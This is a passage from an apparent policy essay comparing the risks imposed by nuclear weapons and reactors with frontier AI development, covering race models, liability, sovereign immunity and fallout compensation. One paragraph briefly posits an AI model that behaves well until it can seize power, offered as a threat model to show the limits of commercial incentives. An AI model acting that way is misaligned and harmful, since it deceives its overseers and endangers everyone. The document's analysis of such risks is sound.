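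Nobody knows how well deterrence works. No two nuclear states have fought an all-out war since 1945, but that is one stretch of history, and luck might explain it. Part of the benefit is also circular, because American and Russian weapons protect each country from the other's arsenal. Hansson's rule is about the whole system, and if neither arsenal existed, neither country would need this protection. The remaining benefit comes from any conventional wars that the weapons prevent. It could still be large, since the Second World War killed tens of millions of people.

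The fisherman in Ghana would also benefit if nuclear weapons prevented another world war. But nobody keeps an arsenal to protect Ghana, and he could starve if deterrence failed. He bears a similar risk to his life for a much smaller share of the protection. This puts him uncomfortably close to the position of Hansson's lower class.

A trade like the one between drivers wouldn't help him. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states may keep nuclear weapons, and Ghana has promised never to acquire any. Giving every country a bomb would make the arrangement more equal but nearly everyone less safe. The treaty offers countries like Ghana help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear states will negotiate disarmament. Those five states still have their arsenals more than 50 years after the treaty came into force.

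A government could reply that it owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. Hansson accepts a similar point about individuals: he has a greater duty to help his own children than his neighbor's. This duty to help may justify a father in spending his savings on his own child, but it doesn't follow that he may protect the child by exposing the neighbor's to a chance of death. Self-defense is also a better excuse for endangering an attacker than for endangering a bystander, and in the worst famine scenario that Robock and colleagues review, the great majority of the dead would be bystanders. National defense may therefore justify a good deal of risk to a hostile state, but much less to everyone else.

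### Promised benefits and private gains

Runaway AI would spread the danger fairly evenly, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the shareholders of the company that built it. Any unfairness would therefore have to lie mainly in how the benefits are distributed.

AI developers promise enormous and widely shared benefits. Anthropic says that AI could speed up scientific discovery, revolutionize healthcare and improve education. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from 2024, one by Sam Altman and one by Amodei, that make even grander promises. According to the paper, Altman wrote that everyone's life could be better than anyone's is now, and Amodei imagined defeating most diseases and doubling the human lifespan.

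If even part of this came true, the fisherman could gain more than an investor would. Better medicine for his children might be worth more to him than another billion dollars would be to someone who already has several. Patients aren't treated unfairly merely because a drug company's shareholders also gain. So profit alone doesn't show that the system fails Hansson's test.

But the test requires an actual system that works to the fisherman's advantage, and so far he has mostly been given a forecast. A company normally sells to people who can pay, and no institution guarantees him a share. Barkett observes that the essays' most prominent beneficiaries, such as the sick and poor in developing countries, had no part in producing this vision of the future. He also argues that both essays treat advanced AI as inevitable and present the companies as indispensable rather than as commercial businesses.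 Company leaders who see things this way may feel little need to ask the fisherman whether he likes the deal.

Governments could solve part of this problem through taxes, without changing who owns the companies, if they spent some of the money abroad. The fisherman would be worse off with a state laboratory that reserved its discoveries for its own citizens than with a company that sold its discoveries cheaply everywhere.

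The pace of AI development is harder to justify to the fisherman. AI might leave him better off than he would be without it, but he might do better still if companies built the same systems five years later and more safely. Sick people who would die during those five years have a strong reason to want faster development, and so does a company that hopes to beat its competitors. Hansson's rule requires sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person to the risk. The fisherman might accept the sick people's reason, especially if he is ill himself, but a company's wish to reach the market before Google gives him no reason to risk his life.

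### If another driver would jump anyway

AI developers also argue that stopping wouldn't remove the danger because someone else would build the technology. Anthropic (2026) made this argument in February 2026 when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original aim was to make companies work urgently on safety. A company that had said a certain kind of model was unsafe to train without particular protections would have to hurry to develop them.

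Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In its new policy, Anthropic says that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It argues that if a careful company paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* was more critical of the change.

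Häggström's taxi driver could make the same argument. If his refusal to jump the bridge would put his passengers in a taxi with a more reckless driver, they might be safer with him. But the argument depends on what the other driver would do, and the first driver has an interest in thinking badly of him. It also depends on the first driver's jump not encouraging the other to go faster. In AI, a company that releases a better model may lead its competitors to spend more and test less.

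Every company can say this about the others. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. The research group GovAI worries that competitors will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Still, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice.

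A driver who says he is jumping a bridge only because the next driver would should be glad if the police closed it. An AI company that makes the same argument should support limits that bind everyone, including itself. Some companies have moved in this direction. In September 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted help slowing down. Supporting a specific law that would delay its next model would be better evidence of the company's sincerity than a general request.

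American companies often name China as the rival that would continue if they stopped, which brings their argument close to the one from national defense. Amodei argued in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how large a lead would matter, how it would turn into military domination, how China would react if the United States were ahead instead, and why the United States should expect to keep control of a machine powerful enough to decide such a contest. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, wants the two countries to make safety a shared priority. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed,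 sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for limits on AI.

The builders of the atomic bomb had a better version of this excuse because they feared that Germany would build one first. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Trinity test went ahead in July. The United States was still fighting Japan, so it had other reasons to want the bomb, but it was no longer racing Germany to build one. Anyone who imposes a risk because of a rival should therefore keep checking whether the rival is still competing.

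### Reactors sold to the market

American nuclear power offers some evidence on whether profit makes companies careless. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned the country's reactors. Regulators set prices to cover the utilities' costs plus a return, so a utility didn't lose much if a reactor stood idle. Several states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies that relied on what they earned in the market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others thought they would manage the reactors better.

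Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{sold}_{\text{after}} - \text{sold}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{kept}_{\text{after}} - \text{kept}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose yearly incidents fell from ten to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. The estimated effect of the sales would be two fewer incidents a year, because two of the four fewer incidents at the sold reactors would probably have disappeared anyway. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the reactors' size and technology.

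Hausman looked at initiating events (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The sold reactors also produced much more electricity. Hausman cites earlier work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that put the increase at 10 percentage points, and one might expect reactors that run more to have more accidents.

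Her explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so an independent owner loses a lot of money when it sits idle. A safety problem that shuts it for weeks costs the owner far more than the repairs do. On this account, the profit motive made owners more careful.

The effect may be much smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research, and found a much weaker effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019) responded to the criticisms in *Comment*.

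A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that the sales improved safety. But Lei and Tsai didn't find the decline in safety that people worried about profit had predicted. Their reanalysis covered only the initiating events, not the fires or the radiation exposure. The most cautious conclusion is that the sales did no obvious harm to routine safety and may have helped.

This research tests what happens when a reactor's owner faces market prices. It provides little evidence about what would happen if a government bought the reactor, because it doesn't compare private owners with the state. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) explains that the utilities that sold the reactors were mostly investor-owned companies themselves. The reactors that stayed with utilities belonged partly to private companies and partly to government bodies, according to Benson's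 *Unbundling the Atom* (2019).

Benson extended the comparison to other countries, though he studied the reactors' reliability, not their safety. Opening markets was associated with large improvements in the United States and Canada but small ones or none elsewhere. France, where one state-controlled company runs the reactors, used to have more reliable plants than the United States. But from 2009 to 2018, American reactors were available 92% of the time and French ones 73%. The type of ownership can't explain both France's earlier lead and its later lag.

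Regulation may matter more. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors that had longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events, even after adjusting for many other differences. But something about those plants or their owners might explain both the long reviews and the good records. Hausman also thinks her result depends on a regulator strong enough to shut an unsafe plant, because otherwise an accident would cost the owner less. She suspects that an owner might skip repairs at a plant about to close, since the owner would have few future profits to protect. An AI company running out of money could face a similar temptation.

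Even perfect data on small incidents would reveal little about disasters. Suppose a reactor has one chance in 100,000 of a catastrophic accident each year, and that selling it makes this ten times as likely. Fifty such reactors would run for ten years with an expected number of catastrophes of

$$50 \times 10 \times 10^{-4} = 0.05$$

There would be about a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the sales would look harmless. Hausman had to assume that reactors with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a big one. This is reasonable for faults that cause both, such as poor maintenance, but less reasonable for a danger that never shows up in normal operation.

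AI companies have similar incentives for some kinds of safety. If a chatbot insults customers or deletes their files, they will complain and may leave, so the company has a commercial reason to fix it. But a model that behaved well until it could seize power would make money the whole time. Reactor owners also face a regulator that can close the plant, and even they would not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because their liability is limited. Evidence from the closely regulated nuclear industry is therefore a poor reason for confidence about AI companies, which are lightly regulated.

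### A race without a profit motive

A reactor owner who stops for a week of extra maintenance loses a week's sales but can sell electricity again the week after. If the first company to build a very powerful AI gets most of the benefits, a developer that stops for a week could lose almost all of them to a competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build such an AI.

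In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

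A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

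$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{chance of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster. With *μ* = 1, the results for a few cases are:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
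| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

These levels of safety are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Two teams at maximum enmity would both prefer complete safety to a 50% chance of disaster, because each would still win half the time. But if both chose complete safety, either could gain by being slightly less careful, so they would need an enforceable agreement to maintain it.

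Information about capability can increase the risk. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has less room to be careful. AI companies constantly publish test scores that let competitors compare their models. Secrecy isn't an easy solution, because it can interfere with the trust that an agreement requires, as Armstrong and colleagues note. The information that increases the risk in their model is about capability, so the result doesn't justify companies hiding their safety problems.

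The model is crude because it assumes that only the winner's AI matters, that every team dislikes every other equally, and that precautions always slow a team down. Its percentages show that a race can be very dangerous even if every team fears a disaster and nobody is greedy, but they are not forecasts.

The equations have no term for profit. Enmity could come from losing customers or equally from fear of living under a rival's power, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust "between nations and groups". In the race between states to build the atomic bomb, fear of a German lead kept Oppenheimer and Compton working in 1942, despite the worry about igniting the air. Compton later said that Nazi slavery would have been better than the end of mankind, which puts his enmity slightly below 1, but evidently not low enough to make him stop.

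States may well be more hostile to one another than companies are. If OpenAI lost to Google, its investors would lose a lot of money, but they would probably not consider this as bad as the end of the world. A government might come much closer to seeing a rival state's victory that way. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product, *en*. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 and two governments with an enmity of 1 both give a product of 2, so with *μ* = 1 the chance of disaster would be 50% in either race.

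## Liability, immunity and the enforcement of safety rules

A company or government may be less willing to neglect safety if it expects to pay for the damage. Courts can make it compensate its victims, and regulators can fine it or shut it down before anyone gets hurt. But a company usually doesn't have enough money to cover the worst damage it could do, and governments are often immune from liability.

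### A company with too little to lose

Lawyers call people or firms judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court says they owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects safety. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that leaves them owing $100,000 just like one that leaves them owing $30,000, since either would take everything they have. Companies are in the same position, and limited liability ensures that their owners lose no more than they invested. Victims can't claim the owners' other property when the company runs out of money.

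Suppose a disaster would do damage *L*, and the company responsible has assets *A*. The most it can lose is the smaller of the two, min(*L*, *A*). If its managers care only about money and the chance of disaster is *p*, they will choose the precautions that minimize

$$\text{cost of precautions} + p \times \min(L, A)$$

To give everyone else's losses their full weight, they would have to use *L* instead.

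To take an invented example, imagine an AI model that could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. Its developer has assets of $500 billion. A $10 billion precaution would cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The average loss that the precaution prevents is

$$\text{for society: } 0.005 \times \$10 \text{ trillion} = \$50 \text{ billion}$$

$$\text{for the company: } 0.005 \times \$500 \text{ billion} = \$2.5 \text{ billion}$$

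The precaution would save society far more than it costs. But the company would spend $10 billion to save itself $2.5 billion, so it declines. It would take the precaution only if it had at least $2 trillion to lose.

This assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under the negligence rule, where a company pays only if it wasn't careful enough. If a court counted the precaution as sufficient care, a company that took it would owe nothing after a disaster. The precaution would then remove the company's entire 1% chance of losing $500 billion, which is worth $5 billion. That is still less than the precaution costs, but a company with more than $1 trillion would now take it. However, a careful company pays nothing for the risk that remains. In the example, the remaining 0.5% chance of disaster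 has an expected cost to other people of $50 billion.

A judgment-proof company may also do things it shouldn't do at all. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can lose only its $100 million.

Requiring companies to buy insurance could help. Full coverage at a fair price would cost the AI developer $100 billion without the precaution and $50 billion with it, so the developer would spend the $10 billion on the precaution. At those prices it might not build the model at all, which would be right if the model wasn't worth the risk. But if the insurer can't check whether the company took the precaution, the premium will be the same either way, and a fully insured company will have no financial reason to be careful. Insurers would probably find it hard to check a frontier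 model when its own makers can't reliably predict what it will do. The insurer would also be judgment-proof, because no insurer could pay out $10 trillion.

A government could instead admit only companies with enough assets to cover the damage. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this requirement can keep out firms that it would be better to admit, just because they have few assets. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, the requirement would keep out every company in the world.

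Regulation and criminal law don't depend on how much money a company has. A regulator can order a precaution if it knows enough to identify it. The threat of prison may also deter an executive whose company has nothing more to lose.

Legal penalties, like elections, work only if someone survives to impose them, so liability can't deter a company or a government from causing a disaster that no court survives. It might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly if the same carelessness also causes smaller disasters that courts can punish.

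### Suing the government over fallout

A large state is much harder to bankrupt than a company. The US government collects more than $5 trillion a year and can borrow or raise taxes if it needs more. But sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent, makes it hard for the state's victims to get compensation.

Congress partly waived the federal government's immunity from lawsuits in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over the carelessness of federal employees much as they could sue a private employer. The act makes an exception for "discretionary" functions, which courts take to mean decisions that involve policy judgment, and the exception applies even if officials abuse their discretion. This makes it much harder to sue over fallout from an atomic bomb test than over being hit by a mail truck.

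Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission set off more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over about 500 deaths and injuries they blamed on the fallout. A federal judge tried 24 of the claims as a sample and in 1984 found the government liable for nine. He ruled that the commission had failed to measure people's exposure properly or warn them adequately. It had decided not to test milk, for instance, because testing might alarm the public.

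An appeals court threw out all nine awards. Judge Logan (1987), in *Allen v. United States*, wrote that Congress had left the commission to decide how to protect the public, so its safety plans were discretionary. The victims had argued that immunity should cover the decision to test bombs but not the way lower-level staff carried it out. The Supreme Court had just rejected that distinction in a case about aircraft inspections. To win, the victims needed to show that staff had broken a specific rule, for example by skipping a measurement the commission had ordered, and they couldn't. Logan thought the victims were probably right that the government could have planned better, but that didn't make it liable. He acknowledged that a private party might have had to pay for the same injuries.

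This reasoning gives an agency an incentive to keep its safety rules vague, because its staff can't break an instruction they never received. It also gives the government the most protection for its most serious decisions.

Logan defended the rule by arguing that the government had weighed public safety against national security, and that judges shouldn't second-guess the result. That is a reasonable view of who should decide whether to test bombs, but it doesn't explain why the people downwind should bear the harm. Judge McKay, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the king could still do no wrong in all but trivial matters. He noted that many people had read the 1946 act to mean that the citizens who benefit from a government program would together pay for the injuries it causes. Sharing the burden this way seems fair, especially if officials act in the public's name, as Dorfman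 and Harel believe.

The immunity has limits. In *Prescott v. United States*, brought by 220 people who had worked at the Nevada test site, the court refused to let the government use the exception to end the case before trial. But in *Begay v. United States*, uranium miners who said the government had failed to warn them of the dangers lost because of the same exception.

### Payment without a lawsuit

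Congress offered some of the victims another remedy in 1990, 28 years after the last of the Nevada tests in question. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act pays a fixed sum to people who were in specified places at specified times and later developed a listed disease. They don't have to prove that fallout caused the disease, as the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014) explains. This is a big advantage over a lawsuit, because doctors can't tell a cancer caused by fallout from one that would have developed anyway.

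The law expired in 2024, and the Justice Department stopped taking new claims. Congress revived and expanded it in July 2025. People who lived downwind of the tests now receive $100,000, up from $50,000. The law also now covers all of New Mexico, so New Mexicans who lived near the Trinity test became eligible 80 years after it. By November 17, 2026, according to the Justice Department (2026), people had filed more than 67,000 claims under the renewed law, and the department had approved over 14,000 of them and awarded more than $1 billion. The department's *Awards to Date* (2026) lists another 27,313 approved claims, worth about $1.37 billion, from downwinders who applied before the renewal.

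The official who announced the latest total was unusually frank about the state imposing a risk on its own people, saying that the recipients had been "subject to increased risk of disease to serve the national security interests" of the country. The department still calls the money "compassionate compensation", and Congress can stop offering it, as it did in 2024. New claims are due by the end of 2027, according to *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. A House bill from August 2026 would raise the maximum payment to $150,000 and extend the program by 15 years, according to Exchange Monitor's *House bill would broaden RECA eligibility, raise compensation and extend program* (2026).

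The payments are also small. In assessing safety rules, the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one death at more than $13 million, over 100 times what a downwinder's family receives. A successful lawsuit against a solvent company could bring much more than the government's payments. But the company might go bankrupt before everyone had sued, whereas the government was still there to compensate people for tests it had carried out six decades earlier.

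### The Marshall Islands

The United States exploded its largest bombs in the Marshall Islands, which it then governed as a trustee for the United Nations. It conducted 67 tests there between 1946 and 1958. Together they had more than 7,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026).

In the 1980s the islanders sued in American courts for more than $5 billion. While the cases were pending, the two governments agreed on a settlement, which took effect in 1986. The United States provided a $150 million fund as part of what the agreement called a "full and final settlement", and a new Nuclear Claims Tribunal would decide compensation claims. Briscoe (2025) reports that the tribunal awarded over $91 million for personal injuries and $2.3 billion for property damage, but the fund was empty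 by 2009. Even before then, the tribunal awarded more than $307 million to the people of Utrik Atoll when it had almost nothing left to pay them with, according to RNZ's *Nuclear Claims Tribunal awards compensation to Marshalls atoll*.

The original $150 million was about 6% of what the tribunal eventually awarded:

$$\frac{150}{91 + 2{,}300} \approx 6\%$$

This overstates the shortfall somewhat, because the fund earned income and the United States gave other help. The Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress* cites estimates that the United States spent over $500 million on compensation and related assistance between 1954 and 2004. The settlement also allowed the islands to ask for more if circumstances changed, and they did. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands*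 (2023), new agreements in 2023 appear to have included $700 million for a trust fund, and the islands' negotiator hoped to use part of that money for people harmed by the tests. In October 2026 the UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council that the Marshallese were still waiting for justice.

RNZ (2023) contrasts this with the treatment of Americans. When the domestic program needed more money, Congress provided it, and total payments passed $2 billion. Yet the bombs tested in the Marshall Islands had over 90 times the explosive power of those tested in Nevada. The most likely explanation is that Utah and Nevada elect members of Congress and the Marshall Islands don't. People without a vote have little leverage when compensation depends on a legislature's goodwill.

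The fisherman in Ghana would have an even weaker claim. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes harm suffered in foreign countries, and under international law Ghana's courts generally can't hear claims against another state over its military acts. If OpenAI harmed him, he could at least try to sue it in Ghana or California, though he would need a lawyer and good evidence and might win nothing. In this respect, a foreigner can hold a company to account more easily than a state.

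### A public cap on private liability

Governments sometimes limit companies' liability as well. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because a serious accident could ruin them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 both to protect the public and to encourage the industry.

Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, explain how the act worked in their day. Each reactor's owner bought $160 million of private insurance. If an accident did more damage than that, the owners of all the country's reactors, about 100 of them, would each pay up to $5 million. Together the two layers came to

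$$\$160 \text{ million} + 100 \times \$5 \text{ million} = \$660 \text{ million}$$

Neither the reactor's owner nor the firms that built it owed the public anything beyond that amount. In exchange, the owner accepted strict liability for a serious accident, so victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone had been careless. The limit has since risen to about $16 billion, and in 2024 Congress extended the act to 2065.

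The act is often criticized as a subsidy because it leaves the public to bear the cost of the worst accidents, but a utility with $100 million couldn't have paid for such an accident anyway. Victims may well do better with $660 million from the whole industry than with the remaining assets of one bankrupt company. Congress also set the limit openly, by a vote, which doesn't happen for most victims of judgment-proof companies.

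The effect of shared liability on reactor safety depends on how the payments are set. Every owner pays after an accident at any reactor, so each has some reason to care how the others run theirs. But if they all pay the same amount, a careful owner pays as much as a reckless one. Dubin and Rothwell modeled how quickly the owner of an average reactor would install a new safety system, using assumed costs. The owner would wait 3.58 years if each reactor's share was $65 million regardless of its safety, but 1.65 years if installing the system cut that share by 30%.

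Insurance premiums also provided a second estimate of the danger. Reactor owners paid an average of $800,000 a year for the private layer of insurance. From this, Dubin and Rothwell estimated that the insurers were charging as if a reactor had about a 0.9% chance of a serious accident each year, at least 30 times the regulator's estimate. Either the insurance was extremely expensive to administer or the insurers thought reactors were more dangerous than the regulator did.

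A similar scheme for AI would make each company pay part of the cost of a rival's disaster, which would give it a reason to report the rival's bad practices. But shared payments would cover only a small fraction of $10 trillion. AI is also a young industry with only a few leading companies, so the pool would be small and insurers would have little history to base prices on.

### What AI companies owe

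Congress has not passed an equivalent of Price-Anderson for AI. Frontier AI companies in the United States have neither a special cap on what they owe for a catastrophe nor a duty to insure against one. They mostly face the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, which varies from state to state. In August 2025, for example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, used it to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

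A suit over a catastrophe would be harder to win. If terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon, the company could argue that the terrorists caused the deaths, or that they would have made the weapon without the model. Victims would also have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, which is difficult when nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe. A company that took every known precaution might not be negligent even if it left everyone in considerable danger. Strict liability, which American courts apply to blasting with explosives, would remove the need to prove negligence, but it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to AI development.

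The European Union has moved closer to strict liability. Under a directive adopted in 2024, makers of defective products, including software, must pay for the injuries they cause even if they weren't careless. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Victims must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect hurt them, although a court can presume either when the technology makes it too hard to prove. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability.

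Regulators can also impose fines without waiting for a disaster. California's disclosure law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion. Neither fine would be enough to make the company in the invented example spend $10 billion on a precaution. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the market, which could cost the company far more than a fine.

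### When governments regulate governments

Evidence from ordinary pollution rules suggests that a government that owned a dangerous technology would not follow safety rules better than a company would, even though it has no shareholders to satisfy. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American laws. They used 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011 for the Clean Air Act, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people, for the Safe Drinking Water Act. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

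After adjusting for differences in size, location and past violations, among other things, they found that the public facilities broke the rules more often:

| Facilities | Kind of violation | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | High-priority breach | 20% more likely |
| Water utilities | Breach of health standards | 14% more violations |
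| Water utilities | Failure to test or report properly | 29% more violations |

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. Only about 5% of power plants and hospitals had a high-priority breach in a given year, so being 20% more likely to have one is a difference of about one percentage point. The failures to test and report are probably the most revealing, because they are mostly the managers' fault, whereas a utility can breach a health standard just because it draws from a dirty river.

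Regulators also seemed to treat public offenders more gently than private ones. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were about 20% less likely to be fined. They were also 1% less likely to receive a penalty of any kind, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal action, but those two differences could be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by what public and private bodies each have to lose. A private plant can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers. A public one has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or prices, and voters may object. Public bodies also have less to fear from penalties. A fine on a city hospital takes money from the public that the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't put the hospital out of business. Konisky and Teodoro note that the Environmental Protection Agency could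 hardly threaten to close the US Navy. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. When the courts stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, from finishing a dam because of the Endangered Species Act, the Authority got Congress to exempt the dam.

This differs from Hausman's comparison of reactors, where every owner ran commercial plants and the regulator could credibly threaten to close any of them. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, however, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities were too varied to compare. Their adjustments also might not fully account for public hospitals and utilities, which may take on harder jobs that private firms avoid. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*,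 Konisky warns against treating the results as a simple argument for privatization. He suggests governments could also give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson examined how 728 private and 1,787 government facilities in six states responded to enforcement of the Clean Water Act between 1997 and 2016. According to the University of Kansas summary, *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, government facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but action against private facilities had no significant effect.

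That is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalties don't work on governments. Public managers may care about embarrassment or professional pride as well as money, while the penalties on private firms may have been too small to matter. Government facilities also differed from one another. City sewage plants released more illegal pollution than private facilities, but they reported more diligently, and regulators took action against them more often. Other government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, polluted illegally less often than private ones and received less attention from regulators.

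The two studies give reason to doubt that a government laboratory would obey safety rules just because it was public, but they don't show that public ownership makes a facility safer or more dangerous. How well the rules worked would depend on whether someone outside the laboratory could check its compliance and impose consequences on its managers.

Even this may not apply to civilization-scale risk. A regulator can measure pollution before and after a fine, but it can't measure the chance of an accidental nuclear launch that way. The facilities Konisky and Teodoro studied also mostly belonged to cities and states, and a regulator would find it much harder to confront a national government running a secret weapons program.

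The Atomic Energy Commission both planned the Nevada nuclear tests and wrote their safety rules. Since the late 1980s, a separate federal board has overseen safety at American nuclear weapons plants, but it can only make recommendations, not fine the plants or order them to close. Even a regulator with those powers might hesitate to use them for fear of weakening the country's deterrent. Congress could more easily create a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous training run at a private AI company. An order to stop would be more credible as long as the government didn't depend on that company for its defense.

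## What government involvement in AI changes

By early 2026 the Pentagon was running Anthropic's model, Claude, in its information systems, although Congress had never decided whether to allow Anthropic to build such a model. So a government can be closely involved with AI and still leave the decision about everyone's safety to a company. The table lists seven forms of involvement, from weakest to strongest, and what each would normally provide in a country like the United States.

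| Form of involvement | Public authorization | Openness | Decision-maker whom voters can remove | Accountability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toleration | None | Whatever companies publish or disclosure laws require | No | Ordinary lawsuits |
| Voluntary commitments | None | Slightly more, if companies publish the audits | No | Ordinary lawsuits |
| Mandatory testing or licensing | Yes, if the legislature sets the terms | Depends on the law | Indirectly, through the regulator | Fines and closure, but perhaps fewer lawsuits |
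| Government as customer | For the use, not for building the model | Often less | Only for the use | Suppliers may escape lawsuits |
| Compulsion | For the order, under a general law | Often less | Only for what the order covers | The law protects companies that obey |
| Public-private or allied project | If legislatures approve it | Probably less | Partly | Depends on the agreement |
| Nationalization | If a statute creates it | Probably least | Yes, at elections | Sovereign immunity |

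As the last column shows from top to bottom, the more a government commits itself to a technology, the harder it often becomes for victims to sue anyone.

### Whether silence is permission

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *Norm and Action* (1963), distinguished two kinds of permission. An act has weak permission if no rule forbids it, and strong permission if the authority has considered it and decided to allow it. A landlord who has never thought about tortoises has weakly permitted a tenant to keep one. If the tenant asks and the landlord agrees, the permission is strong, and the landlord can't later claim not to have known.

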